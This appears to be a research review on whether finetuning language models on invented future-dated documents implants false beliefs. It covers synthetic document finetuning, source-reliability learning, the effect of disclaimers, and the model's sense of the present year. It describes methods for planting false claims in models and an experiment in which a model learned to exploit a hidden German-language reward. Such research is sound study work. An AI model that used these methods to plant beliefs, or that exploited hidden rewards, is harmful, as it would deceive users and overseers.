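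With enough data, even small models could recite the descriptions in reply to new prompts. Acting on the descriptions was harder, and larger models did it better. This fits the later finding that variety in synthetic documents matters most when the model has to apply a claim. A thousand reposts of one Mars entry should therefore have less effect than a thousand different texts that assume the same discovery.

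A fact in a model's training data can affect the model's later training even if the model rarely uses it. The same team rewarded a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, for writing positive film reviews, and secretly gave a reward ten times as large for any reply in German. The prompt was in English and mentioned Pangolin. After 500 training steps, a model previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time. A control model trained without those descriptions never found the larger reward.

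A more recent model than GPT-3 also had difficulty with this kind of task. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, then reversed the test by showing it replies in one chatbot's style, presented as its own, and asking for its name. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin from replies in German. It struggled with a chatbot that always answered yes-or-no questions wrongly and with another that used words beginning with vowels. In the vowel case, seeing the examples made it less likely to give the right name. However, when the researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of the vowel habit, it picked up the habit more fully if it had already been trained on the descriptions.

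### How far a learned fact reaches

Part of the mechanism may be simple. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, finetuned Gemma 3 12B by training a small set of added weights, then examined how these weights changed the model's activations. In several tasks, the weights pushed the activations in nearly the same direction whatever the text, even in a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. One model had learned to choose the safe option in invented scenarios. When the researchers translated this model's direction into words, many of the top results meant "cautious" or "reduce". Adding a single fixed vector to the original model could produce similar behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model already has a general concept, such as caution, and that finetuning mostly pushes it towards that concept.

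If invented documents work in the same way, they might also affect responses to prompts that don't resemble them. A model trained on entries dated 2045 might treat life on Mars as more likely in any conversation. But the experiments taught habits, functions and the identities of places hidden behind code names, so it is uncertain whether the results extend to contested claims. Adding the same vector every time can also have effects that depend on the prompt. In one task, it was enough to make the model take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and play safe otherwise.

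Models also learn associations that are arbitrary or false. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) finetuned five models on facts about fictitious people. The data gave both a city of residence and a language for some people, and only the city for the others. The models filled in the missing languages well, since people who live in Paris usually speak French. They also filled in missing facts when the pairing was arbitrary, as when everyone who lived in a certain country wrote code in Java. The researchers ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them, counting the top answer as zero. The intended answer had an average rank of 0.00 to 0.13 for the real link between city and language, and 0.15 to 4.55 for the arbitrary or false links. Four examples of each pairing were enough for the model to learn an association.

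Retrospective documents could contain accidental patterns of this kind. If a developer generated entries about 500 open questions and the disputed claim turned out to be true in every entry, a model might learn that disputed claims turn out to be true. It could then become too confident about questions the documents don't mention. These experiments didn't test for that, but their models learned this sort of association from very few examples.

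Other inferences are hard for models when they have to recall the facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on questions that require a chain of facts, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the models combined up to three of them correctly at least 94% of the time. From memory, they combined two facts correctly only 37 to 64% of the time and four facts at most 12% of the time, although they knew each fact separately. Berglund and colleagues found the same difficulty in 2023. Their best model scored 9% when the prompt referred to "Latent's AI assistant" and the fact that the company Latent had released Pangolin appeared only in a separate training document.

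In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ability to combine facts depends on its training text. Their models answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but failed to combine two facts about people who had never appeared in text that combined such facts. The researchers tried nine ways of adding combined facts to pretraining. This helped the models answer new questions about the people in the added text, but never about anyone else.

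A claim about fossils on Mars would probably affect a model's quick answers most on subjects that the documents connect with Mars. Documents that also discuss mission budgets, school textbooks and the search for life on Europa would extend the effect to those subjects. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can apply the claim more easily, because it can first write down what it remembers and then work from that text.

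### Two news sources that disagree

Berglund and colleagues also ran a small experiment on conflicting sources. They invented 60 chatbots and wrote two incompatible descriptions of each, one headed "TechNews" and the other "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no source, which agreed with one of the two. The researchers set the reliability of TechNews by varying how often these unsourced descriptions agreed with it. They then asked the finetuned GPT-3 about the other 20 chatbots, for which the training data contained only the two conflicting descriptions.

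| Share of unlabelled descriptions that agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave the TechNews version for the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had learned to follow TechNews, and did so even for chatbots where nothing else in its data favoured either account. This result fits well with Section 1's description of a model that treats different kinds of document separately. The test questions named no source, so the model answered in line with the unlabelled text in its data, which usually matched TechNews.

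Like other rates of agreement, these figures don't show how confident the model was. If TechNews is right 75% of the time and BusinessNews is right the rest of the time, a reader should give the TechNews version a credence of 0.75. The observed 92% could come from a model that has that credence and usually gives the more likely answer, or from one that is much too confident in TechNews.

This experiment also required the model only to recall a description. When the researchers combined conflicting sources with the harder task of acting as the chatbot, their early results were inconclusive.

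### Tags with a track record

A source's reliability might affect which of two accounts a model believes after reading both, and it might also affect how much the model learns from what it reads next. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) examines the second possibility. For example, if a Wikipedia page gives "bgn" as another name for Charles Darwin, and a post on the forum 4chan gives "qwe" as another name for Marie Curie, a person who has found Wikipedia more reliable will absorb the first statement more readily. The researchers built an artificial version in which random six-character strings replaced the two sites, so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge of the sources.

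In the first stage, the researchers finetuned Pythia, an open research model with 2.8 billion weights, on data about famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. Some documents were questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do?" followed by "Queen". Others were definitions made up of a tag, an alias and a name, which in effect stated, for example, that xyz was Cleopatra. The definitions for about 1,000 people carried one tag and agreed with the answers, while those for another 1,000 carried a second tag and were wrong. A wrong definition might identify "abc" as Socrates when, according to the answers, abc lived in the United Kingdom. Only the definitions with the first tag therefore helped the model predict other documents.

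The second stage contained only definitions, about 320 under each tag, for new people with new aliases. Without questions, nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The researchers then asked about the new aliases, counting the defined person as correct under both tags. The model answered more questions correctly about people defined under the reliable tag, even though it had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, with almost identical training losses. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later documents.

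They describe the differences as small but significant, and the effect held over 20 runs with different random tags and aliases. The gap was wider when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. They then varied how reliable the tags were in the first stage. When a tag was right half the time, the model ignored it, and the gap grew as the tags became more reliable. At 95% reliability, the model relied more on false definitions under the good tag than on true ones under the bad tag, even though its training data included answers that showed which definitions were true.

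In the second stage, the researchers introduced a third tag that the model had never seen. On the direct question about names, the model did better with definitions under this new tag than with those under the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, and when they merged the two stages into one, the model absorbed more from definitions under the reliable tag. Still, the first result suggests that the model had mainly learned to discount the bad tag, and did not discount a kind of source it had not seen before.

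The mechanism is still unclear. The model may have learned that one tag means "is" and the other "is not", but in a 2024 post with the same title as the paper, Krasheninnikov points out that this doesn't explain why the tags' meanings would change how training updates the weights. Alternatively, the model may store both kinds of definition and retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers. However, probes trained on the model's activations during a question could not identify which tag the alias's definition had carried. The first stage may instead change the direction of later updates, so that learning a definition under the reliable tag also improves the answers to questions about it. The team's measurements partly support this explanation. The effect also weakens with larger training batches, as expected if this is correct, but so does the model's general performance.

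If the probe result holds more widely, a source's reliability could influence a model during training without the model keeping a usable record of the source. Asking the model where it learned about fossils on Mars would then be of little use.

The experiment used artificial data, and the effect mostly depended on the name coming last in the definition. Among Pythia models, it became noticeable only in those with at least a billion weights. It isn't specific to one network, though, since the researchers reproduced it in Llama 2, in a tiny model trained from scratch and in an image classifier.

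Sutradhar and Roger show something similar for facts in the prompt. Their general model was trained to accept whatever appeared inside a special tag. When they tagged false claims from two public datasets that were not part of this training, the model accepted about 16% of them after training on 100 tagged facts and about 60% after training on 4,000.

### Credible names in the documents

Retrospective documents usually get their authority from content, such as named laboratories and a scholarly tone. *Believe It or Not* tested this kind of credibility, and its researchers cite implicit meta-learning as the reason for the test. They took their finished synthetic documents and had a Claude model produce four revised sets, changing as little else as possible:

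- The first set replaced invented people and institutions with real, well-known ones.
- Another replaced them with believable fictional ones.
- A third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility.
- The last kept the content but put the technical language into lay terms.

The trained models agreed with the implanted claims to the same extent whether the names were real, fictional or missing. Lay language lowered agreement on some tests, mainly the one in which the model compares full descriptions of the true and false versions. But those descriptions are highly technical, so the drop may only reflect how much they differ from the plain wording used in training. *Believe It or Not* also notes that rewriting the documents in lay language often made them more generic. The drop is therefore weak evidence that models give more weight to experts than to lay writers.

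The form of the text had some effect. Given the same number of tokens, documents such as articles and reports implanted claims better than plain expository text. Invented conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents if the model trained on both sides of the conversation. Training only on the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice, worked less well.

The source mattered in the implicit meta-learning experiment but not in *Believe It or Not*. These results may not conflict, because each random tag in the first experiment had a track record. The model had seen about 1,000 definitions under it, along with other documents that confirmed or contradicted them. Nothing in the finetuning data of *Believe It or Not* showed that claims attributed to a famous university were more useful than unattributed claims.

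This can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining gives a model evidence about how reliable real institutions are. A Llama model was trained on a great deal of text from and about well-known universities, and models use such knowledge when sources appear in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models pairs of equally plausible but conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, each attributed to a different source. The models followed a consistent ranking of the sources by credibility, although repeating a claim could reverse their preference. It is therefore puzzling that replacing a fictional institute with a famous one had no effect in training.

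Several features of the test may account for this. A name inside a document is weaker evidence than a label identifying the document's source, because hoaxes also cite famous universities. Each model also trained on only one account of the disputed fact, so it never had to choose between sources, as GPT-3 did with TechNews and BusinessNews. Finally, the researchers revised their full set of documents, usually several times the number needed to teach the more plausible claims, and a modest effect of credibility could easily disappear at that volume. Repeating the test with 1,000 or 2,000 documents, and with two sets that contradict each other, would be a fairer comparison.

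The two findings are therefore compatible. But the result in *Believe It or Not* limits how much protection we can expect from a model's general knowledge of sources. After training on enough consistent documents, a model can come to believe a claim even when no credible source appears to support it.

### What this predicts for retrospective documents

Together, the experiments suggest that a model will discount the retrospective framing only if training has shown that texts framed this way do not help to predict other texts. This is an inference, since none of the experiments used documents with this framing. It concerns what the model learns, and a model could recognise the framing and still learn the claim. Similarly, the Llama model rated its training documents as highly synthetic but still learned their claims.

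The 2045 entry probably starts with an advantage because it is written like an ordinary encyclopedia article, and such articles are an excellent guide to what other texts contain. A model that had learned to rely on text in the flat past tense of reference works would probably absorb the entry more, if anything. The main sign that something is wrong is the date. The third tag in the implicit meta-learning experiment suggests that a model with no experience of such dates won't discount text that carries them by default.

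Labels may also need to be specific before they help a model much. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tested labels placed in front of pretraining documents. With full web addresses as labels, a model trained on 60 billion tokens performed as well as one trained without labels on 100 billion. Labels for quality and topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other labels could also speed up training, but only if they were fine-grained. These experiments measured learning speed, not belief. Still, "dated in the future" is a coarse category that covers novels, forecasts and misprints, which differ greatly in how well they predict other text.

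Models can favour the truth to some extent on settled matters, even without labels, but they have little basis for doing so on open questions. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. The models tended to prefer the correct answer, although matching the frequencies would have produced no preference. That tendency weakened when the errors followed a pattern the models could learn. In the larger models, the share of probability on the correct answer then fell from about 5 percentage points above the neutral level to about 7 below it.

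Rules connect the correct answers in mathematics to one another. No comparable body of text exists yet for the true answer about Mars, but an author can make a large set of invented entries as consistent as they like. The model could learn to discount those entries only from other questions, where it has seen both a retrospective document and the real outcome.

A developer could supply that experience by training the model on, for example, retrospective documents about 1,000 resolved questions, with most of the documents stating the wrong outcome, alongside ordinary reports of what happened. If implicit meta-learning works here as it did with random tags, the model should then learn less from new retrospective documents, though the small effects in the original experiment suggest the reduction would be only partial.

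The same process could work in the other direction if a developer who wanted accurate documents kept only those whose outcomes proved right. The model would then learn that retrospective documents are reliable and be more likely to believe the next one, whether or not its author had guessed correctly.

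## Documents that say they are false or pretended

A model needs many examples to learn that one kind of document is unreliable. It would be simpler to put a warning on the 2045 entry, such as a note in the first line that it is made up. *Believe It or Not* tested such warnings and found that they weakened belief mainly in the most outlandish claims. An instruction to pretend that the claim was true worked much better, but it fully prevented belief only when the training texts were conversations.

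### Warnings at the top of a document

The researchers wanted to know whether future models might resist implanted beliefs because they recognise their training documents as false. To simulate this, they told the model that the documents were false. One warning, at the top of every synthetic document, described the text as "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts.

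Both warnings lowered agreement with egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. More conspicuous warnings, such as "a fake document from Makebelievistan", didn't stop the model from coming to believe the plausible claims. The researchers also tried invented conversations, with the warning at the start of either the user's question or the assistant's reply. The warning worked slightly better in the question, but again only for egregious claims.

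When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the warnings and recognised that the content was false. The researchers suggest that the model either doesn't use this ability during training or uses it and learns the false claims anyway.

One reason to expect this is that knowing the false story lowers the training loss on the rest of the document, whether or not the first line calls the story false. To keep the claim out of its ordinary answers, the model would have to learn that the story applies only after such a warning, and learning this would do little to lower the loss. The warning may help the model keep an egregious claim separate from what it already knows, because it has strong contrary knowledge, but it has much less of this knowledge when the claim is plausible.

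This result is stronger evidence than the earlier finding that Llama could tell its documents were synthetic, though both count against the idea that models keep different kinds of document separate. The warned documents all carried the same explicit warning and the test questions carried none, so a model that kept them separate should have answered much as it did before training. However, the large number of documents may have hidden a modest effect, as it may have in the test of credible names.

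### Instructions to pretend

In the third condition, the researchers trained the model on conversations that each began with instructions. These set out the false story, labelled it as false and told the model to "pretend as if these facts are true". When the researchers removed the instructions and asked their test questions normally, the model no longer agreed with the implanted claims, even the plausible ones.

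This condition differed from the first warnings in both format and content, so the researchers also tried the instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents. Together with the warnings, this gives four combinations:

| Training text | With a warning that the content is false | With an instruction to pretend that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less belief in egregious claims only | No belief in egregious claims, but only partial protection for the others |
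| Conversations | Less belief in egregious claims only | No belief in any class of claim |

In documents, the instruction substantially lowered agreement on the test in which the model compares full descriptions of the true and false versions. But only the combination of conversation and pretence prevented belief completely. A developer would normally train on the Mars entry as a document, so opening it with "Imagine that it is 2045" would probably give partial protection at best.

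### Why pretending might prevent belief

The researchers think that the instruction puts the model into a role, and that training then changes the part of the model that plays roles rather than the part that normally tells the truth. They also suggest that models are less critical of text in the format used for pretraining, which would explain why the instruction worked less well in documents. On this account, a model is protected only if it both recognises a text as false and treats its own output as pretence.

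*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers some support. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, using 300 in-character answers for each. They then ran truth probes on statements that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where the model's average score was 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones, training raised the scores of the outdated beliefs by only 0.05, although the model played the characters convincingly. When the researchers wrote one of these beliefs into the model's previous answer and then challenged it, the model defended the belief 14% of the time.

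They compared this with a more intensive method that first trained the model to prefer in-character answers over its usual ones, then finetuned it on self-descriptions written as the character. Probe scores rose by 0.12, and the model defended the outdated beliefs 62% of the time. A role that a model has practised enough can therefore start to affect what it treats as true, so role-play isn't a reliable barrier. The comparison with pretended facts is loose, because the character-trained models had instructions to play the character during the tests, whereas the pretending model was tested without its instructions.

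Another explanation, which doesn't depend on roles, is that the background instructions already contained the false story, so the model could answer correctly from its prompt without storing the story in its weights. Suppose that, when asked about oven temperatures, a model gives the token "450" a probability of 0.05 without the instructions and 0.95 with them. The loss on that token is then 3.0 without the instructions and 0.05 with them. Training pushes up the model's score for the token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the push is 19 times weaker when the story is in the prompt.

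Sutradhar and Roger provide evidence for this second explanation, because their general model also trained with each false fact in its prompt, but without any instruction to pretend. At the lowest of three learning rates, belief in the false facts rose when the tag was present and stayed at its original level when it was absent. At the two higher rates, the model believed the facts even without the tag. The result also depended on mixing ordinary conversations into the training data. When the researchers trained on the documents alone, the false facts appeared in many answers that had no tag.

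This explanation has a weakness too, because the longer warning in *Believe It or Not* also summarised the false story before each document, yet the model still came to believe the plausible claims. A summary may leave more for the weights to learn than the full story does, and a model that has just read a warning may assign a lower probability to text that repeats the falsehood.

The model may instead have learned the claims but tied them to the instruction, so that it would state them only after similar instructions. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) wanted their models to use implanted facts in specific tests, so they put the actual test prompts before the training documents. This was their most effective way of getting models to recall the facts, although some models then began to write like web pages and became much worse assistants.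 Text placed before a document can clearly become a cue for its contents. But the standard procedure in *Believe It or Not* also puts a short marker before every document, and models trained this way still assert the claims when asked directly without the marker. A cue alone therefore doesn't explain the complete absence of belief.

A fairly simple experiment could help separate these explanations. After training a model to pretend, researchers could tell it to play the same role again but leave the story out of the prompt. If the model had stored the claims as part of a role or linked them to a cue, it should reproduce some of them. If it had only been reading them from its prompt, it would have none to recall.

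All three explanations make the same prediction for a retrospective document with no label, because it has none of the features that might have protected the pretending model. The Mars entry doesn't ask the model to play a role, no prompt supplies the outcome in advance, and the text has no special opening to which the model could attach the claim. The explanations differ more on a novel set in 2045. If roles matter, the novel might do little harm, because a model may treat narration as a kind of performance. If having the story in the prompt matters, the novel offers no protection, because novels don't summarise their plots at the start.

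### Implanted facts and hypothetical scenarios

A model might also mark invented material internally when the text has no label. *Believe It or Not* gives a hint of this in its harder truth probe, which the researchers trained partly on implanted falsehoods. They analysed the probe with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. They examined the 20 features most closely aligned with the probe, in either direction.

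A feature for false statements about geography and history ranked third, as one would expect of a truth probe. A feature for hypothetical scenarios ranked fourteenth and also pushed the probe towards "false". It responded to questions such as what would happen to a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light, or how much helium it would take to lift an elephant. This feature is the basis for the suggestion that models store some implanted facts like hypotheticals, though the researchers caution that a different representation need not mean disbelief.

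The examples are all physically absurd, and so are some of the implanted claims, such as honeybees that break the sound barrier. The feature may therefore have helped the probe by detecting impossible physics rather than whether the model had read the claim in an invented document. If so, it would not help with a claim that breaks no physical law, such as fossil microbes on Mars. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* also argues that common linear probes do not find reliable directions for truth.

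In a further test, the researchers removed the implanted true facts from the probe's training data, so the probe could use any trace left by synthetic documents as well as signs of falsehood. It then detected more of the false claims about events before the knowledge cutoff, but still classified every claim about events after the cutoff as genuine knowledge. If the model had represented those invented futures as hypothetical, this probe would have had a good chance of detecting this.

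### Realistic documents about invented events

Most of these experiments repeat a single claim thousands of times. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) studied what models retain from fewer documents about many invented events. GPT-4o devised 100 events, including the launch of AI-driven ice cream carts, and wrote about each one as news, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. The documents resembled ordinary web text, but their people and places did not exist.

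The researchers added these documents to the training of several base models, at a rate of 5% invented text to 95% ordinary web text. They then asked multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had been unable to answer without seeing the documents. For the main comparison, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on two-thirds of the events and kept the rest back:

| Questions about | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
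|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events the model had never read about | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The model improved by about 13 percentage points on both sets, and gained only about half a point more on events it had read about. The researchers conclude that it had learned few of the individual facts and mainly the general character of the invented documents, which helped it pick likely answers. Part of the gain came from a flaw in the test. The phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in nearly a third of the questions, usually as an obviously wrong answer. Of the questions about training events that the model newly got right, 26% were ones where it had previously chosen this phrase.

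The results fit the earlier finding that varied documents teach more than bare statements. Structured fact sheets about the events produced the smallest gains, although the model had memorised most of them. Larger models gained more from the documents than smaller ones did.

If retrospective documents work in the same way, a model that reads a few entries on each of several hundred open questions may learn more about how invented futures tend to go than about any one outcome. Writers of such entries probably favour dramatic discoveries over decades without progress, so the model could start to predict breakthroughs even on questions that none of the entries discuss. This would harm calibration without firmly implanting any single claim. However, such documents would normally make up far less of the pretraining data than the experiment's 5%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether a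 share of 0.0005% or less would have any observable effect.

### Famous fiction and new inventions

Language models can distinguish some fiction from fact. For example, they classify Hogwarts as fictional even though the novels describe it as a real place. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether training on false documents damages this ability. To score a model, they took the average probability it assigned to "real" for 24 real things and subtracted the average for a set of fictional things. A score of 1 means perfect separation. Some of the fictional things were famous, and others, such as the Ondari River, were newly invented.

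Models trained on unlabelled documents about a single false fact became worse at telling newly made-up things from real ones. The general model, which had seen each false fact in a tag, kept most of that ability and could still tell famous fiction from reality. Training on documents that present one false claim as true can therefore make a model worse at judging whether other things are real.

Famous fiction is probably easier to recognise because it is familiar. Reviews, interviews and encyclopedia articles identify Hogwarts as fictional, and a model can learn from those texts as well as from the novels. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes published fiction, which models may know from their training text, from newly invented names, which they cannot have seen. It mainly finds that a model's beliefs tend to be more stable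 where the material is familiar.

The laboratories and the sceptic in the Mars entry would be unfamiliar to a model, and perhaps no other text would mention them. Separate documents that describe the entry as invented might therefore do more than a warning inside it to keep a model from believing it. This is only an inference from how models treat famous fiction, but a developer could easily test it by adding a few thousand such documents to the training data.

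## Future dates and the model's sense of the present year

The Mars entry includes dates but no warning. Suppose a model's training text otherwise ends in 2026, and it then trains on an encyclopedia from 2045 that reports a discovery in 2038. The model might treat the dates after 2026 as a sign that the text is fiction. It might instead change its assumption about the current year, so that 2038 is in the past and the discovery is history. Or it might keep that assumption and store the claim with its date.

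### Late dates as a sign of fiction

Models sometimes take a date later than they expect as a sign of fiction or trickery. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes using Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model's summarised reasoning placed that date in the future and treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model also accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year, and accepted the date only after it got access to the web. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives examples from February 2026 in which the model called genuine search results satire or a simulation, though it nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

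In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked models whether news passages from after their training data were fabricated. The models classified nearly all of the invented passages as fabricated, but also nearly half of the genuine ones. This looks more like a tendency to classify anything recent as fabricated than an ability to detect inventions.

A late date can make a model more likely to favour a text. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of equally relevant passages and asked which was more relevant to a search. They then gave the chosen passage a publication date of 1980 and the other a date of 1 January 2025. This reversed up to a quarter of the choices, although 2025 lay beyond the training data of all the models. However, the models were judging relevance rather than truth, and 2025 was a much less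 strange date for them than 2045 would be.

A model may doubt a document it reads in a prompt but still learn the document's claims when trained on it. Llama learned claims from synthetic documents that it could tell were fake. The poorest drafts in *Believe It or Not* even contained unfilled "Name Here" placeholders, and fixing such flaws made relatively little difference. An unexpected year therefore probably does little to stop a model from learning the document's claims.

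### Two measures of the present year

To find out what year models take the present to be, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two measures. One relies on grammar. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was" or "were", and after "In 2040 there" it should predict "will", "is" or "are". The researchers repeated the prompt for a range of years and compared the probabilities of the two groups of words. The associative year is the first year y for which

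P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

They grouped the present with the future because English often uses the present tense for both, as in "In 2040 there is an election". The five words accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average, so ignoring other continuations left out little.

The declared year is the average of the model's answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

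In 13 base models, the associative year differed from the end of the pretraining data by an average of 0.85 years. It was exact for four models, too early for eight and too late for one. An older method, based on which dated version of a text the model predicts best, was off by an average of 2.71 years.

The associative year appears to come from the statistics of the training text. OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, has two stages of pretraining. The researchers counted how often each tense followed phrases such as "In 2020 there" in samples from each stage. By these counts alone, the present was 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. Between the stages, the associative year moved from 2022 to 2024 in the version with 7 billion weights and from 2021 to 2023 in the version with 1 billion. Later training on conversations hardly changed the associative year of either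 version.

After pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2's declared year averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years across prompts. Finetuning on example conversations brought every answer to 2023. When the researchers removed all examples containing numbers of 1000 or more, the answers still agreed, but on 2021. Conversation training therefore seems to teach the model to answer consistently, while the years in the data help determine which year it gives.

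A model's stated training cutoff can also be a poor guide to what it knows. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that Grok-4 gave November 2023 as the end of its training data, although its knowledge ran to late 2024.

### Attempts to move the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move both years to a chosen target, mostly in the smaller OLMo 2. The simplest method was a system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the user's message. It read "The current year is" followed by one of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. In a version finetuned with a line of this kind, the declared year matched the target 94.6% of the time, and the associative year matched it 1.7% of the time. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt.

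Some newer models responded more to the same prompts. Across nine models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, the associative year matched the target in 0.3% to 53.3% of cases. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, declared the right year every time. Since size had no consistent effect and the largest model tested had only 27 billion parameters, it is hard to predict how the strongest current models would respond.

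The researchers also changed the training data. They took the conversations normally used to finetune OLMo 2, added a fixed number to every number that could be a year, and trained eight versions of the model. In the version shifted by 18 years, for example, the Second World War ended in 1963. They then asked for the year without giving a date in the prompt:

| Shift in the data | Target year | Declared year | Associative year |
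|---|---|---|---|
| −35 | 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| −18 | 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| −15 | 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| −6 | 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| +6 | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| +18 | 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| +35 | 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| +200 | 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

Counting only exact matches, the paper reports that the associative year reached its target in one of eight models and concludes that this year resists finetuning. That conclusion fits the backward shifts and the jump of 200 years. But the models with targets of 2041 and 2058 moved most of the way, and a document from 2045 falls between those years.

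The three models that moved forward switched tense at or near the target year, but across all the years tested they scored worse than a model that gave each tense a probability of one half. The researchers computed the log score for the tense that would be right if the target year were the present, and averaged it over every year from 1900 to 2250. Lower is better, and even probabilities would score 0.69. The three models scored 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52.

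The year of the first flip is also an incomplete summary. The model with a target of 2223 scored 0.31, the best of the eight, although its associative year was 2022. Its score would have been at least about 0.40 if it had preferred the present or future tense for all 201 years from 2022 to 2222, so it must have preferred the past tense for some of them. The shifted data may not explain the score, because a model trained without it scored about the same when its prompt gave the year as 2223.

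Finally, the researchers edited the model's weights directly. An edit aimed at the phrase "The current year is" moved the declared year exactly to each of the eight targets, but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. Another edit, which used many pairs of years and tenses in phrases such as "During 2035 they", brought the associative year within six years of every target, while the declared year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

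### Evidence for separate mechanisms

The two years seem to depend on different processes inside the model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the researchers ran the grammar prompt with different years, such as 1960 and 2040, and copied part of the activations from one run into another. Across a broad band of layers, copying a single direction at the last token of the year was enough to produce the expected verb tense. A random direction did so only 14% of the time, which matched the share of pairs where the tense should have stayed the same. When the researchers switched off parts of the network, the early layers at the year and the late layers at the final word mattered most. Models recall facts in a similar way, so a model may retrieve "past" for 1960 much as it retrieves "France" for Paris.

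They found no such regular pattern for the declared year. Switching off parts of the network often had the largest effect at the first word of the prompt, even when that word had nothing to do with time. Otherwise, the parts that mattered changed with the prompt's wording, for example between "What is the current year?" and "Date today:".

Tests with four kinds of prompt in one model revealed no pattern, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a shared mechanism could be spread over many places. The weight edits are better evidence because each one changed one year and left the other almost unchanged.

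### What this implies for documents from 2045

Results from Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that a modest set of retrospective documents could teach a model that laboratories found fossils on Mars in 2038 without making it treat 2038 as past. The model might report the discovery but, when asked the date, say that it is 2026. The training loss does not directly penalise this inconsistency. However, the study did not train models on invented future events or examine whether models believed claims about them.

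It is hard to estimate how many documents would move the associative year. If it depends on counts of years and tenses, the size of the corpus matters less than how much of it mentions 2038. Ordinary text rarely mentions that year, so a few thousand entries with sentences such as "In 2038 there was a second discovery" might outweigh everything else the model has read about it. The model might also come to treat 2038 as past while still treating 2031 as future.

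The tense boundary may matter little for undated questions. The researchers also tested prompts that named an event instead of a year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, after the models' data ended in 2023, but the models preferred the past tense for every event tested, including the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. A model may therefore write about the discovery of Martian fossils as a past event regardless of what year it thinks it is.

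Finetuning on a small dataset can sometimes shift a model's apparent era more broadly. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reprints the abstract of a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, who finetuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century on unrelated topics, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens finetuned GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from books of 1905 to 1914. A program that dates prose then placed the model's writing close to that of the period, though the researchers say this test is not very sensitive.

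Finetuning can change which year's facts a model gives, as well as its style. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, found that Llama 2 mostly answered questions with facts from around 2019, although its training data ran to 2022. Finetuning it to answer as of 2022 improved its answers for that year by up to 62%, even when the questions mentioned no date. The researchers could also shift its answers back to 2010.

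All of these experiments shifted models' sense of the present to periods that their pretraining text describes in detail. For 2045, that text contains only forecasts and science fiction, so retrospective documents would have to supply most of the detail about the period. A large and consistent set might do so, but there is no direct evidence either way.

### Claims that depend on the stated year

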